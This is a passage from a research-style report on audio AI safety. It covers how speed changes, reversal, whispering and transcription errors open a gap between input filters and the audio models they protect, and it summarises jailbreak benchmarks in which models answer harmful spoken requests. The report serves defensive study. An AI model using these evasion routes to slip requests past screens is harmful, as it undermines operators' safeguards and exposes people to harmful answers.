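Elbanna attributes the drop to what those three models learn. They train by predicting hidden parts of speech, which requires learning which sounds tend to follow which, and reversal breaks those patterns. A plot of wav2vec 2.0's final outputs for ten speakers, which places similar outputs close together, supports this. The recordings formed two main clusters, one forward and one backward, and did not group clearly by speaker. The model's output evidently contains strong information about the direction of the speech, although nobody had trained it to detect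 that.

The experiment didn't test whether any model recovered words, and accuracy at identifying speakers isn't evidence that a model can do so. A classifier can identify a voice with little regard to the order of the sounds, but distinguishing words depends heavily on that order. Engineers also build speech recognisers from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which both lost accuracy.

### Why the words are so much harder

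Reversing a whole recording disrupts both the encoder and the decoder of a recogniser such as Whisper. Training has tuned the encoder's first filters to patterns such as a silence followed by a burst, but in the reversed spectrogram the burst comes before the silence. Later layers combine these unfamiliar patterns over longer stretches of audio, so the error spreads.

The text so far normally helps the decoder, but here it favours the wrong continuation. Even if the encoder identified each word, the decoder would have to continue from "tonight leaves train last", which is unlike almost anything in its training data. The output may not look like a failure, because recognisers sometimes invent fluent text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech,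 though the rate may differ for reversed speech.

The main obstacle is probably a lack of suitable training. In *Probing Human Articulatory Constraints in End-to-End TTS*, Khadse and Kopparapu (2026) trained text-to-speech models on about 40 hours of one man's recorded speech. One model learned from ordinary text and recordings, and another from text spelled backwards ("dlrow olleh" for "hello world") and recordings played backwards.

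The backward synthesiser learned its task at least as well as the ordinary one. When Khadse and Kopparapu turned its output forwards and transcribed it with a small version of Whisper, the word error rate was 10.8%, compared with 17.3% for the ordinary synthesiser. The gap nearly vanished, at 9.4% against 9.6%, when they divided the text into short groups of letters instead of single letters, and it was also small with a different type of synthesiser. The results therefore don't show that backward speech is easier to learn, but they suggest that it is no harder for a neural network, even though people can't produce it naturally.

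In another experiment, Khadse and Kopparapu trained a speech synthesiser on backward text paired with forward speech. Its attention mechanism learned to match the first letters of the text with the end of the recording. Attention can therefore run through a recording in the opposite direction to the text if it is trained to do so.

A recogniser trained on backward recordings with transcripts of the original words would probably learn to transcribe backward speech. This is an inference from speech synthesis, where the network produces speech instead of recognising it. The training data of general-purpose models presumably contains very few such examples, since people seldom publish reversed speech with a transcript.

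### Tests of audio language models

No one appears to have published a score for how many words a 2025 or 2026 audio language model recovers from wholly reversed speech. Noever and McKee (2025) come closest in *Moravec's Paradox* with what they call an auditory Turing test, a collection of audio puzzles that they expected people to solve and machines to fail. The puzzles included overlapping voices, heavy noise, slurred or spliced words, echoes and reversed speech.

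Each model attempted 131 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model did best, transcribing nine correctly (6.9%). Whisper's base model got six right, and its smallest version got one. Noever and McKee put reversed speech in the same category as echoing and spatial audio. They report that people could identify some backward words in short clips, whereas the AI transcriptions "failed almost entirely" on this category.

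This only weakly supports the expectation that whole reversal defeats speech models. The paper gives no separate score for the reversed clips, and the puzzles were so hard that the seven models together solved only 2.6%, so a near-total failure on reversed speech hardly stands out. The paper is also inconsistent about how well people did, giving an average of 52% for nine volunteers but elsewhere describing human performance as near-perfect. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the result doesn't show what they can do.

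Giving the models more attempts, or telling them what kind of distortion to expect, made little difference. But for overlapping voices, accuracy rose significantly when Noever and McKee used other software to separate the voices before transcription. They conclude that the failures come from how the models process sound, not from their command of language. They didn't try the equivalent for reversed speech, which would be to reverse the recording again before transcription.

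*Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024) is a broader benchmark, with 180 tasks for models that accept speech and other sounds, such as birdcalls and coughs. None of its speech recognition tasks uses reversed speech, though they cover dialects, mixed languages and a target speaker, among others. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) relied on the same benchmark, so a good result there wouldn't show that the model can recognize reversed speech.

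In the arrow-of-time task, a standard test in video research, a model must decide whether a clip is running forwards or backwards. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) uses the task to study how video models process order. An audio version would be easy to make, and the two clusters in Elbanna's plot suggest that some speech models would do well at it. But detecting the direction is much easier than recovering the words. Most people notice at once that speech is running backwards and still can't understand any of it.

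Current models may not be able to follow wholly reversed speech, though some might. A model is unlikely to transcribe a long reversed sentence reliably, because training examples are lacking and earlier models failed. It seems more likely to pick out an isolated word, particularly one made of steady sounds, which the phoneticians in Pellegrino and colleagues' study also identified more easily.

### Turning the recording round first

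Some AI systems can write and run short programs, so they can recover backward speech by reversing the recording, without having to understand it backward. The program only has to put the audio samples in the opposite order. This restores the original, except for any damage done since it was first reversed, for example by compression.

An ordinary recogniser can then do the rest, as Whisper did with the output of Khadse and Kopparapu's backward synthesiser.

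No published study seems to document such a system doing this to answer a request, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose the train question arrives wholly reversed. The input screen transcribes the recording as it stands and gets nonsense, so a transcript filter finds nothing to flag. The system then opens the file with an audio tool, reverses it and transcribes the result. The words "last train" first appear as text at this point, after the input screen has finished. A screen that runs only once, on the original recording, would miss them unless its recogniser could transcribe backward speech. A later check on the restored audio could still catch them.

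A system can undo the reversal only if it has access to the recording itself. An audio language model that receives only the encoder's output has no waveform to reverse, and reversing the order of those outputs wouldn't repair them, because the encoder has already mixed information from neighbouring moments. The system also needs some indication that reversal would help. A user might provide this in writing, in which case a text filter can check the instruction even if the recording is unintelligible. Or the system might detect from the odd sound of the audio that it is backwards.

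To undo local reversal, a program has to know where each segment begins and ends, and a wrong guess leaves the speech scrambled. When the segments are short, the model can usually follow the speech without undoing the reversal. Using a tool to undo it therefore matters most when the whole recording is reversed, and a test of the model without its tools would not reveal this.

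## When do a filter and the model it protects hear different things?

A filter and the model it protects can recover different words from a recording when they receive different versions of it. If both receive the same transcript, a word that the speech recogniser misses is usually missing for both. If the filter receives a transcript and the model receives the sound, the recogniser can miss a request that the model still recovers. A guard model that works directly from the sound avoids transcription, but it may still recover less than the model it protects.

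### One transcript for both

Suppose an operator blocks all questions about the last train, which stand in here for harmful ones. A recogniser transcribes the recording, and a filter checks the text for the words "last train". If the filter finds nothing, a language model answers the same text without receiving the audio.

Now suppose the recogniser drops the word "last". The filter passes the request, but the model doesn't get the word either, so it gives the time of some other train. An error like this makes the product less useful without letting the blocked question through.

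The exception is a transcript with errors that the model can correct. "What time the lass trane leafs tonight" doesn't contain "last train", so a filter that matches exact words would pass it, and a language model would very probably work out what the user meant. Developers sometimes set up such corrections. OpenAI's developer guide *Speech to text* describes giving GPT-4 a list of product names so that it can correct the ones a recogniser has misspelt. A chat model can make the same kind of correction while it answers, without being told to.

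How much a model can repair depends on the alteration. Short local reversals and moderate speed changes often produce small transcription errors, such as an "n" for an "m", which a capable model can correct from context. The transcript of a wholly reversed recording probably has no trace of the original words, so the model cannot recover them. An operator can remove much of the difference between the filter and the model by replacing the word list with a guard model that interprets misspellings about as well as the protected model does.

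### A transcript for the filter and sound for the model

An audio language model often receives the recording directly, while a copy goes to a speech recogniser. The filter checks the recogniser's transcript.

In OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for live voice products, the model takes audio directly while a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech. OpenAI's reference pages warn that the transcript may differ from the model's interpretation and tell developers to treat it as a rough guide. The recogniser runs alongside the model, so the transcript may arrive before or after the response. A developer who feeds the transcript to a filter therefore has to hold back the response until the check finishes.

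*Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives a harmless example. The developer said "My wifi doesn't work" to a Gemini voice model. The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model responded correctly to the wifi problem. A filter searching the transcript for "wifi" would have found nothing.

Another developer reported on the forum of LiveKit, a toolkit for voice applications, that a voice model had understood a conversation but its transcripts contained gibberish (*Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*). Someone replied that the model works on the audio and doesn't convert it to text first. Two complaints can't show how often this happens, but both concern people talking normally to a product, with no alteration to the sound.

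One remedy is to have the voice model write the transcript itself. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) shows developers how to send the model a second request, outside the main conversation, that tells it to transcribe the audio. The stated purpose is to avoid the errors and inconsistencies common with a separate recogniser. The transcript and the answer then come from the same model and encoder, so they should agree more often. Agreement isn't guaranteed, because they still come from separate runs with different instructions.

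### A guard model that takes the sound

An operator can also send the recording to a guard model that takes sound as input. Researchers have begun to build such models, including AudioGuard. The guard doesn't rely on a transcript, so it can't miss an important word because a speech recogniser dropped it. It can also use information that a transcript leaves out, such as a threatening tone or a gunshot in the background.

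The guard can still miss things because it has its own encoder and training. Operators also tend to want a small, fast guard because it runs on every request, and a small guard trained mostly on ordinary speech could fail on fast speech that a larger model handles easily. Building the guard on the same encoder as the protected model would make their failures more alike. If the guard writes no transcript, it is also harder to tell whether a mistake happened because it failed to recognize the words or because it misclassified them.

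### The size of the gap

Let m be the probability that the model recovers the message in a recording, and s the probability that the screen does. The gap is the probability that the model recovers the message and the screen doesn't. If the two succeed or fail independently, that is

gap = m(1 − s)

With m = 0.9 and s = 0.6, the gap is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the model would pick up a message that the screen missed in 36 of every 100 such recordings. The table applies the formula to invented values that roughly match the different cases.

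| Recording | m | s | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Changed speed or short local reversals, with a screen weaker than the model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Whole reversal, model has no tools | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whole reversal, system turns the file round first | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

If a screen fails on almost every fully reversed recording, this does little harm as long as the model can't make out the words either. Once the system can reverse the file, the same screen becomes nearly useless against these recordings.

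For a transcript filter, s must account for both the recogniser keeping the important words and the filter then flagging them. If the recogniser keeps them in 60% of recordings and the filter flags 90% of those, s is 0.54 and the gap grows to 0.41. A model that recovers a harmful request may still refuse it, so the gap doesn't measure how often the system gives harmful answers.

### Why shared errors shrink it

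The filter's errors and the model's errors are usually not independent. A recording with a loud fan or a mumbling speaker is difficult for both, so they tend to fail on the same recordings.

Take 100 recordings, of which 50 are clear and 50 are difficult. The model recovers all 50 clear ones and 40 of the difficult ones. The screen recovers 45 clear ones and 15 difficult ones. Overall, m is still 0.9 and s is still 0.6. Suppose that within each group the successes are independent. The model then has a message that the screen missed in 5 of the clear recordings and in 28 of the difficult ones (40 × 0.7). The gap is 0.33 instead of 0.36. In general,

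gap = m(1 − s) − c

where c is the probability that both succeed, minus the value ms that it would have if they were independent. Shared errors make c positive. When a filter and a model use the same transcript and neither repairs it, they share every error and the gap is zero. The simple formula would give 0.09 for such a system with m and s both at 0.9.

An operator who knows only the share of messages the model recovers (m) and the share the screen recovers (s) can still put useful limits on the gap, which is the share that the model recovers but the screen misses. The gap is at least m − s, because a screen that recovers 60 of 100 messages can't cover all 90 that the model recovers. It is at most 1 − s, the share of all messages that the screen misses. If m is 0.9 and s is 0.6, the gap is between 0.30 and 0.40, however much their errors overlap.

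Speech recognisers share errors. When Mansoor and colleagues ran eleven recognisers on 220 clips in languages other than English, all eleven had a word error rate above 30% on 21 of the clips. If each had failed independently on as many as half the clips, we would expect about 0.1 clips to defeat all eleven. Twenty of the 21 were in Saudi or Emirati Arabic, dialects with no standard spelling, so some of the errors may be correct words spelled differently from the reference transcript. But 23 of the study's 326 speech clips were difficult for exactly one system, and if that system is the filter, such a failure widens the gap between it and the model it protects.

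### Words lost before recognition

Some failures affect only the filter because they happen in software that the protected model doesn't use. For example, if the filter's voice activity detector discards a sentence as silence, even a perfect recogniser can't transcribe it.

Whispering is a good test of whether a filter and a model pick up different things, because a whisper contains words but no vibration of the vocal folds. Mansoor and colleagues used recordings of 107 people reading the same passage in a normal voice and in a whisper. In one of their systems, gated Whisper, a detector named Silero discarded apparent silence before the audio reached the model. The system made errors on 1.0% of normally spoken words but left out 39.1% of whispered ones.

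Silero accounts for only part of that loss. Switching it off lowered the error rate on whispered speech by about ten points. The same deployment also detected speech on the server to cut the audio into segments, and much of the remaining loss may have happened there.

A second deployment of Whisper gives a cleaner comparison. Its word error rate on the whispered readings was 11.5% when it received all the audio and 38.3% when Silero first removed what it classified as silence. When another detector, TEN, did the filtering, the rate was 14.4%. TEN classified 79% of short slices of whispered audio as speech, compared with 37% for Silero. Even at the most sensitive Silero setting that the paper reports, the error rate was still 41.1% on a smaller set of 16 whispered messages.

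On the whispered readings, OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe got 98.4% of words right and gated Whisper got 57.8%. By the limits above, between 40.6% and 42.2% of the words must have been right in the first transcript and wrong or missing in the second. GPT-Live-Transcribe is a recogniser, not an audio language model, but if an audio language model recovered words equally well, a screen built like gated Whisper would miss about two in five of the words the model recovered.

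Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that makes dictation software, and they built the gated system for dictation, not screening. They have released their code and transcripts, so others can check the comparison. They didn't test fast or reversed speech. Both keep the vibration of the vocal folds, so a detector may pick them up more reliably than a whisper.

The language setting can also make a recogniser drop words. With only English selected, Gemini's recogniser, Deepgram's and the second Whisper deployment each lost the non-English part of a two-language recording at least 86% of the time. Sometimes the recogniser gets the words but writes them in the wrong script. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR wrote 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, even though Urdu was selected. A list of forbidden words in Urdu script wouldn't match the Devanagari text.

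### Fluent text that nobody spoke

A gap in a transcript may look suspicious, but invented text often reads like an ordinary sentence, which wouldn't cause a filter to stop the recording.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements, which come from early versions of Whisper. In spring 2023, the researchers used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. When one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a line of a recipe about softened butter in a mixing bowl.

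Invented passages in a transcript can also make a filter block harmless speech. Koenecke and colleagues classed 19% of the invented passages as violent, sexual or stereotyping. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added a "terror knife" and killings. A filter would have had good reason to flag that transcript.

When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had reliably produced invented text still did so. They attribute the improvement to an OpenAI update the previous month that made the service skip silent periods.

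Skipping silence doesn't help much when the recording contains noise. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper's large-v3 model on 301,317 recordings without speech, such as animals, machines and plain noise. It produced text for 40.3% of them, the rate mentioned earlier. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the invented outputs, presumably because Whisper learned from the captions of online videos. If the whole transcript of a long recording is one of these phrases, such as "thanks for watching", the screen should treat the recording as untranscribed, not as harmless.

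Barański and colleagues also tested remedies on speech with other sounds added to it. When the added sounds came before or after the speech, they detected inventions in 21.3% of transcripts without any remedy. Running Silero first cut that to 0.2% and reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. But Silero also lost many whispered words, so an operator who uses it to discard apparent silence gets fewer inventions but loses more speech. A detector such as TEN may offer a better compromise. With any detector, the screen can record how much audio it discarded, so that a recording with only two of its twenty seconds checked doesn't count as fully checked.

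Newer systems seem to do better, though the evidence is thin. In late 2026, Mansoor and colleagues played ten clips without speech to several versions of Whisper. OpenAI's older hosted model, Whisper-1, produced text for all ten, and its newer streaming version produced none. The second deployment, which used large-v3, also replaced all the speech in two short Spanish clips with a stock phrase such as "Muchas gracias". That error is the most worrying for a filter, because the transcript contains a polite phrase in place of the real speech.

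Koenecke and colleagues found invented text by transcribing each recording twice and comparing the results, since the invented part tended to change between runs. This check wouldn't work with the setting Barański and colleagues used, which makes Whisper give the same output every time. According to OpenAI's guide, some of its recognisers can also return the probability of each piece of text. Low probabilities are a reason to distrust a transcript, though one with high probabilities can still be wrong.

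### Recognisers that might answer instead of transcribing

Some recent recognisers are adapted chat models and might respond to the speech instead of writing it down. If someone asked when the last train leaves and the recogniser wrote "At twenty to twelve", the filter would check that harmless answer and never receive the question.

When OpenAI released two recognisers built on GPT-4o, Willison (2025), in *New audio models from OpenAI*, asked whether spoken words that look like an instruction might be missing from the transcript because the model had acted on them. His post quotes an OpenAI employee on a related error in text-to-speech. An earlier audio model, given the text "What is the capital of Italy" to read aloud, would often say "Rome". The employee expected the newer model to do this much less often.

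That example concerns turning text into speech, and Willison had no case of a recogniser making the same mistake. Such a failure is plausible, but its rate hasn't been measured. Whisper is probably less prone to it, because OpenAI didn't train it to follow instructions. An operator can easily test for it by recording a few hundred harmless questions and commands and counting the transcripts that contain an answer.

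### Concepts inside the model that its transcript lacks

If a model can recover something from audio that its own transcription leaves out, even a transcript from the protected model will be incomplete. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Qwen3-Omni, an audio language model from Alibaba.

The language part of Qwen3-Omni has 48 layers, and each one updates a list of numbers for every position in the input. Normally the model converts only the last layer's numbers into words. Fan and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies that conversion to the numbers from an earlier layer. This ranks all 152,064 pieces of text in the model's vocabulary, and a high rank for a word suggests that the layer holds something related to it.

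In the main example, the written question asked which president was forced to resign. When told to transcribe the clip, the model produced only the fragment "The ote". When asked to describe it, the model mentioned a president and some politicians but not Watergate or Nixon. Yet at the audio positions, "water", "gate", "scandal", "president" and "Nixon" each ranked first at some layer. "Nixon" was one of the written answer options, but the audio comes before the options in the input, so they can't explain why the name appeared there.

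Fan and colleagues also ran controls on 140 clips, keeping the written question the same and changing only the sound. From the middle layers, the lens picked the right answer out of four 40.0% of the time with the real clip, 32.2% with a different clip of the same type, and 21.8% with silence. Guessing would give 25%. The sound helped, but the lens did not recover the answer reliably even with the real clip.

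They then tested whether the model uses this information. They took ten clips that the model answered correctly only with the sound, removed the sound, and copied in the middle-layer activity from the run with sound. This restored the right answer for nine of the ten clips. Copying in activity from the last layers restored none.

The example shows that a poor transcript doesn't prove that a model recovered nothing, but it's weak evidence for anything more. Only one clip shows every step from an empty transcript to the answer, and Fan and colleagues chose it for that reason. In a similar clip about the Kennedy assassination, the model transcribed some of the key words, so they count it as only a partial case. They describe their account as qualitative and point out that a failed transcription doesn't prove that nobody spoke the words. They studied one family of models and didn't test harmful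 requests, filters or altered speech.

In a broader comparison from the same paper, covering 1,000 clips, the model scored 7.6 percentage points higher when it answered questions from the sound than from its own written description of the sound. The difference was largest for clips of sounds other than speech and music. But on a set of spoken trivia questions, the model did at least as well from the written version. A written description seems to lose the most information when the answer depends on a noise or a tone of voice, and little when it depends on clearly spoken words.

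### People as another listener

A human reviewer may also make out more or less of the speech than the model does. People make different mistakes from a recogniser, which makes them useful as a second check, but they may not notice speech that sounds like noise.

Earlier security research had produced distorted commands that an older recogniser accepted but no listener managed to transcribe. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, suspected that transcription was too hard a test. They made clips by the same method and asked easier questions in five online experiments with 100 people each. Guessing would have given 50% in every experiment.

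| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips contains English | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip contains English | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the options shown only after the clip | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

People evidently understood some of what they couldn't write down. The arithmetic problems are the strongest evidence, because someone who misses a number in "six minus two" can't work out the answer. Lepori and Firestone checked whether people had guessed from the word "plus" or "minus" alone. On trials where that strategy would have given the wrong answer, people still got 67.8% right.

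The task most relevant to screening is judging a single clip. In that experiment, the clips without English were the distorted clips played backwards, so they had the same length, loudness and frequencies. People identified 63.0% of the forward clips as English, but also 38.5% of the reversed ones. Suppose reviewers with those rates checked 10,000 strange recordings, of which 100 contained a hidden message. They would flag 63 recordings with a message and about 3,800 without one, so only about one flag in sixty would be right. Most real recordings without speech would be easier to dismiss than these close matches, but unaided listening is still a poor first screen.

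The experiments don't show how well people understand ordinary speech played backwards, because software had distorted the clips before they were reversed. A trained reviewer can also do things the volunteers couldn't, such as slow the recording down or reverse it. Lepori and Firestone note that knowing what to expect makes distorted speech much easier to make out, so a reviewer who reads a recogniser's guess before listening may hear that guess in the recording. It's safer to listen before reading the guess.

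### What providers say about their own screening

Companies' public documents describe their safeguards for voice in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from 2024, refers to safeguards at the level of the model and of the surrounding system. Training a model to refuse is a model-level safeguard and screening its input is a system-level one, but the phrase alone doesn't specify whether a screen works from text or sound. In a passage of the card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks clauses in technology companies' documents, OpenAI also reported anecdotal evidence that low-quality sound, background noise and echoes made the model's safety behaviour less robust.

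ChatGPT's voice mode now runs on newer models that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), are trained to respond safely and can listen and respond continuously instead of waiting for the user to finish. Continuous conversation makes transcript filtering harder, because there may be no moment when the user's request is complete and the answer hasn't started. A screen then has to judge partial sentences or be able to interrupt the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a watermark for the models' audio output, which helps people identify synthetic speech but doesn't check what users say.

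Businesses that build on these voice models can choose which model transcribes the user's speech. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's voice models through Azure, requires customers who want a transcript to name the transcription model they have deployed. Two products with the same voice model can therefore use different transcription models, which can miss different parts of what the voice model hears.

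The gap can also change when a provider replaces a recogniser. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-4o-transcribe, one of the two recognisers that Willison wrote about, on 26 February 2027. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* now tells developers who need live transcripts to start with gpt-live-transcribe. The new recogniser may well be better, but a developer who measured the gap with the old one will have to measure it again.

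## How much do these changes weaken safeguards in tests?

In published tests, speeding up or slowing down a harmful spoken request rarely made much difference to whether a model answered it. The main exceptions were two versions of an older open model, SALMONN. Models answered harmful requests much more often in tests that combined speed with other changes and allowed many attempts at each request. No one appears to have published a safety test of reversed speech.

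### Two failures that share a name

People use "bypass" for two different failures. Either an external filter misses the request, for example because the speech recogniser transcribed the audio wrongly, or the model understands the request and answers it when it should have refused. A better filter can fix the first failure, but the second calls for better safety training or a check on the model's answers.

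Most published tests measure only the second failure. Researchers send recordings straight to an audio language model, with no input screen, and calculate the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. That rate depends on two things:

attack success rate = u × a

The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model understands multiplied by the share of those that it answers. If a model understands 95% of requests at normal speed and answers 10% of the ones it understands, the rate is 9.5%. If it understands only 60% of the sped-up copies but answers 15% of the ones it understands, the rate is 9%. The rate barely changes, although the model is 50% more likely to answer a request that it understands. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model refuses reliably or that it can't follow the speech.

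If the operator adds a screen, u becomes the gap from the previous section.

### Speed tested on its own

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed results on speed. GPT-4o and human reviewers sorted 4,700 harmful questions from four existing collections into 2,497 explicit and 2,203 implicit ones, based on how openly threatening they were. Google's text-to-speech software read each question aloud. The researchers then made 20 altered copies of each recording by changing its loudness, speed, intonation, pitch, background noise, accent or emotion.

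Two of the 20 copies changed the speed, one slower and one faster. Both used time-stretching, so the results don't cover resampling.

The test covered nine models, eight of them open, and gave each one attempt at each recording. An answer counted as a successful attack only if Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, classed it as harmful and it was at least 50 words long. The table gives the attack success rate on unaltered recordings and the change in percentage points for the slower and faster copies.

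| | Explicit, unaltered | Slower | Faster | Implicit, unaltered | Slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | +2.8 | −2.6 | 18.3% | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −0.8 | +0.2 | 2.5% | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −4.4 | +1.1 | 6.8% | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +13.3 | unclear | 14.3% | +1.9 | −4.2 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +16.8 | −22.9 | 12.9% | +3.0 | −8.4 |
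| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +2.2 | −0.5 | 2.8% | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | +1.0 | +2.0 | 7.2% | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | +1.6 | −2.2 | 9.0% | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | +0.4 | +1.5 | 0.8% | 0 | −0.4 |

The "unclear" entry is a change of 14.3 points that could be a rise or a fall. A rise would be odd, because the same model's rate fell on implicit questions and the larger SALMONN's rate fell on both sets.

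Excluding the two SALMONN models, slowing speech raised the share of explicit questions answered by an average of 0.4 points, and speeding it up lowered the share by 0.1. Differences between models were far larger. With unaltered audio, BLSP answered nearly half of the explicit questions, while VITA-1.5 answered fewer than one in 25.

SALMONN-13B answered many more explicit questions when the speech was slowed down and far fewer when it was sped up. The drop probably doesn't mean the model became safer. Speeding speech up generally harms recognition more than slowing it down does, so the model may have failed to recognize the words. It may also have written shorter answers that missed the 50-word minimum. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how much each model understood, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

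### GPT-4o-Audio: four more recordings

To save money, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio on a sample of 262 explicit and 237 implicit questions. Of the 20 alterations, background noise raised its rate the most, by 1.7 points. The largest rise from a speed change was 1.5 points, when explicit questions were sped up.

In a sample of 262, 1.5 percentage points is four recordings, so the model answered about six of the sped-up questions, compared with two of the unaltered ones. Even if those six were the original two plus four new ones, a standard paired test gives p = 0.125, which is compatible with chance. On implicit questions, the model answered one fewer when the recordings were sped up.

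The choice of judge matters about as much. Three volunteers read the answers to the unaltered explicit recordings and counted three, five and six successes for GPT-4o-Audio, where Llama Guard had counted two. For the other models they checked, the volunteers' counts gave success rates up to 4.5 points higher than Llama Guard's. A change of one or two points from speed is therefore weak evidence about a model, especially when compared with results from a study that used a different judge.

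### How Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN process altered speech

Cheng and colleagues also compared the numbers that represent each recording at several stages inside three of the models. They plotted these numbers with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map.

In all three models, the sound encoder's output grouped more by type of alteration than by meaning. For example, two different questions with the same background noise tended to be closer together than a noisy and a clean copy of the same question. The models differed in how their language parts handled this output. In Qwen2-Audio, recordings already grouped by meaning at layer 8, and by layer 31 the altered copies were close to the originals. MiniCPM-o-2.6 shifted only partly toward grouping by meaning. In SALMONN-7B, the types of alteration still formed separate groups at layer 31.

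This matches how the models behaved. Nearly every alteration lowered Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate, while several raised SALMONN-7B's by 15 points or more. A plausible explanation is that safety training teaches a model to refuse certain meanings, and the refusal carries over to altered speech only if the model represents that speech much like ordinary speech. But the evidence is a correlation across three models that also differ in size, training data and safety training. t-SNE maps can also exaggerate or hide the distance between groups.

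*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in unaltered speech. LLaMA-Omni answered 9.6% of harmful requests when they were written and 58.9% when they were spoken. On a t-SNE map of its last layer, harmful and harmless requests were separate when written but formed a single cluster when spoken. Qwen2-Audio kept harmful and harmless spoken requests separate, and it answered 6.9% of harmful requests when they were written and 7.3% when they were spoken. A model can evidently learn to refuse typed requests without learning to refuse the same requests when spoken, even at normal speed.

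### What JALMBench adds on speed

JALMBench covers 12 models and 246 harmful requests but doesn't report a separate result for speed. It used the same kinds of alteration as Cheng and colleagues and made 18 altered copies of each request, only two of which changed the speed. The average attack success rate was about 22% for plain speech and 54.2% for the altered set. The rate rose from 3.3% to 5.7% for GPT-4o-Audio and from 5.7% to 9.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

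The average rise is probably due largely to the benchmark's method of counting successes. SpeechGPT's rate rose from 20.7% to 69.5% on the altered set, yet Cheng and colleagues found that almost every alteration of this kind left its rate unchanged or lowered it. The two results are consistent if Peng and colleagues counted a request as answered when any of its 18 copies succeeded.

JALMBench offers a little evidence on the other failure, in which a filter misses the request. Peng and colleagues tried to transcribe the recordings with basic speech recognition so that they could check the incoming requests with a text filter. Changes to noise, speed and pitch had made accurate transcription impossible for some files, so they filtered only the models' answers. They give no error rate, but an operator with a transcript filter would face the same difficulty.

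### Ten open models and twenty tries

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers ten open models, including Qwen3-Omni, Phi-4 and two versions of Mistral's Voxtral. A speech synthesiser read out 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and each model received only the sound. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgements closely matched those of human reviewers.

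Without any added defence, the models answered 7.1% of the plain harmful requests on average. In the test closest to the subject here, each request had 20 recordings: the plain one and 19 altered at random. The request counted as answered if any of the 20 succeeded, and the average rate was 22.3%. (The researchers also tried two defences, which lowered the rates but made the models refuse more harmless requests.)

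The averages hide large differences:

| | Plain recording | Any of 20 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 40% |
| MiDashengLM | 13% | 37% |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7% | 34% |
| Voxtral Mini | 6% | 24% |
| Phi-4 | 2% | 13% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1% | 6% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 3% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 1% |

A low rate can partly reflect a tendency to refuse even harmless requests. MOSS-Audio-4B refused 56% of the harmless requests, compared with an average of 17.1% for the ten models and 25% for Qwen3-Omni.

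The rise from 7.1% to 22.3% doesn't show what effect speed had, because the random alterations combined changes in tempo, pitch, loudness and frequency balance with added noise, echo, compression and silence. Any of these, or none, could explain why a recording succeeded. Feng and colleagues plotted how often each alteration appeared among the successful recordings, but they warn against reading the plots as evidence of cause. They also note that some successes came from recordings with little or no alteration.

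These results mostly concern models' failure to refuse, because the speech stayed clear. Whisper's average word error rate was only 1.9% in a sample of 160 altered recordings, so a transcript filter would have received nearly all the words. The researchers also replaced recordings whose error rate exceeded 25%. This was sensible for testing refusals, but it removed the recordings most likely to get past a filter.

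### How repeated tries raise the count

Allowing 20 tries raises the attack success rate even if the alterations do nothing useful. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 20 tries succeeds 18% of the time, even if the recordings don't improve.

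The same reasoning applies to the ten open models. One of the 20 recordings was the plain one, which succeeded on 7.1% of requests. At least one of the other 19 succeeded on a further 15.2%. If the tries were independent, each altered recording would need only a 0.9% chance of success on a request that the model had refused when it was played plain. If the alterations also turned a few of the original answers into refusals, a single altered recording might be no more likely to succeed than a plain one.

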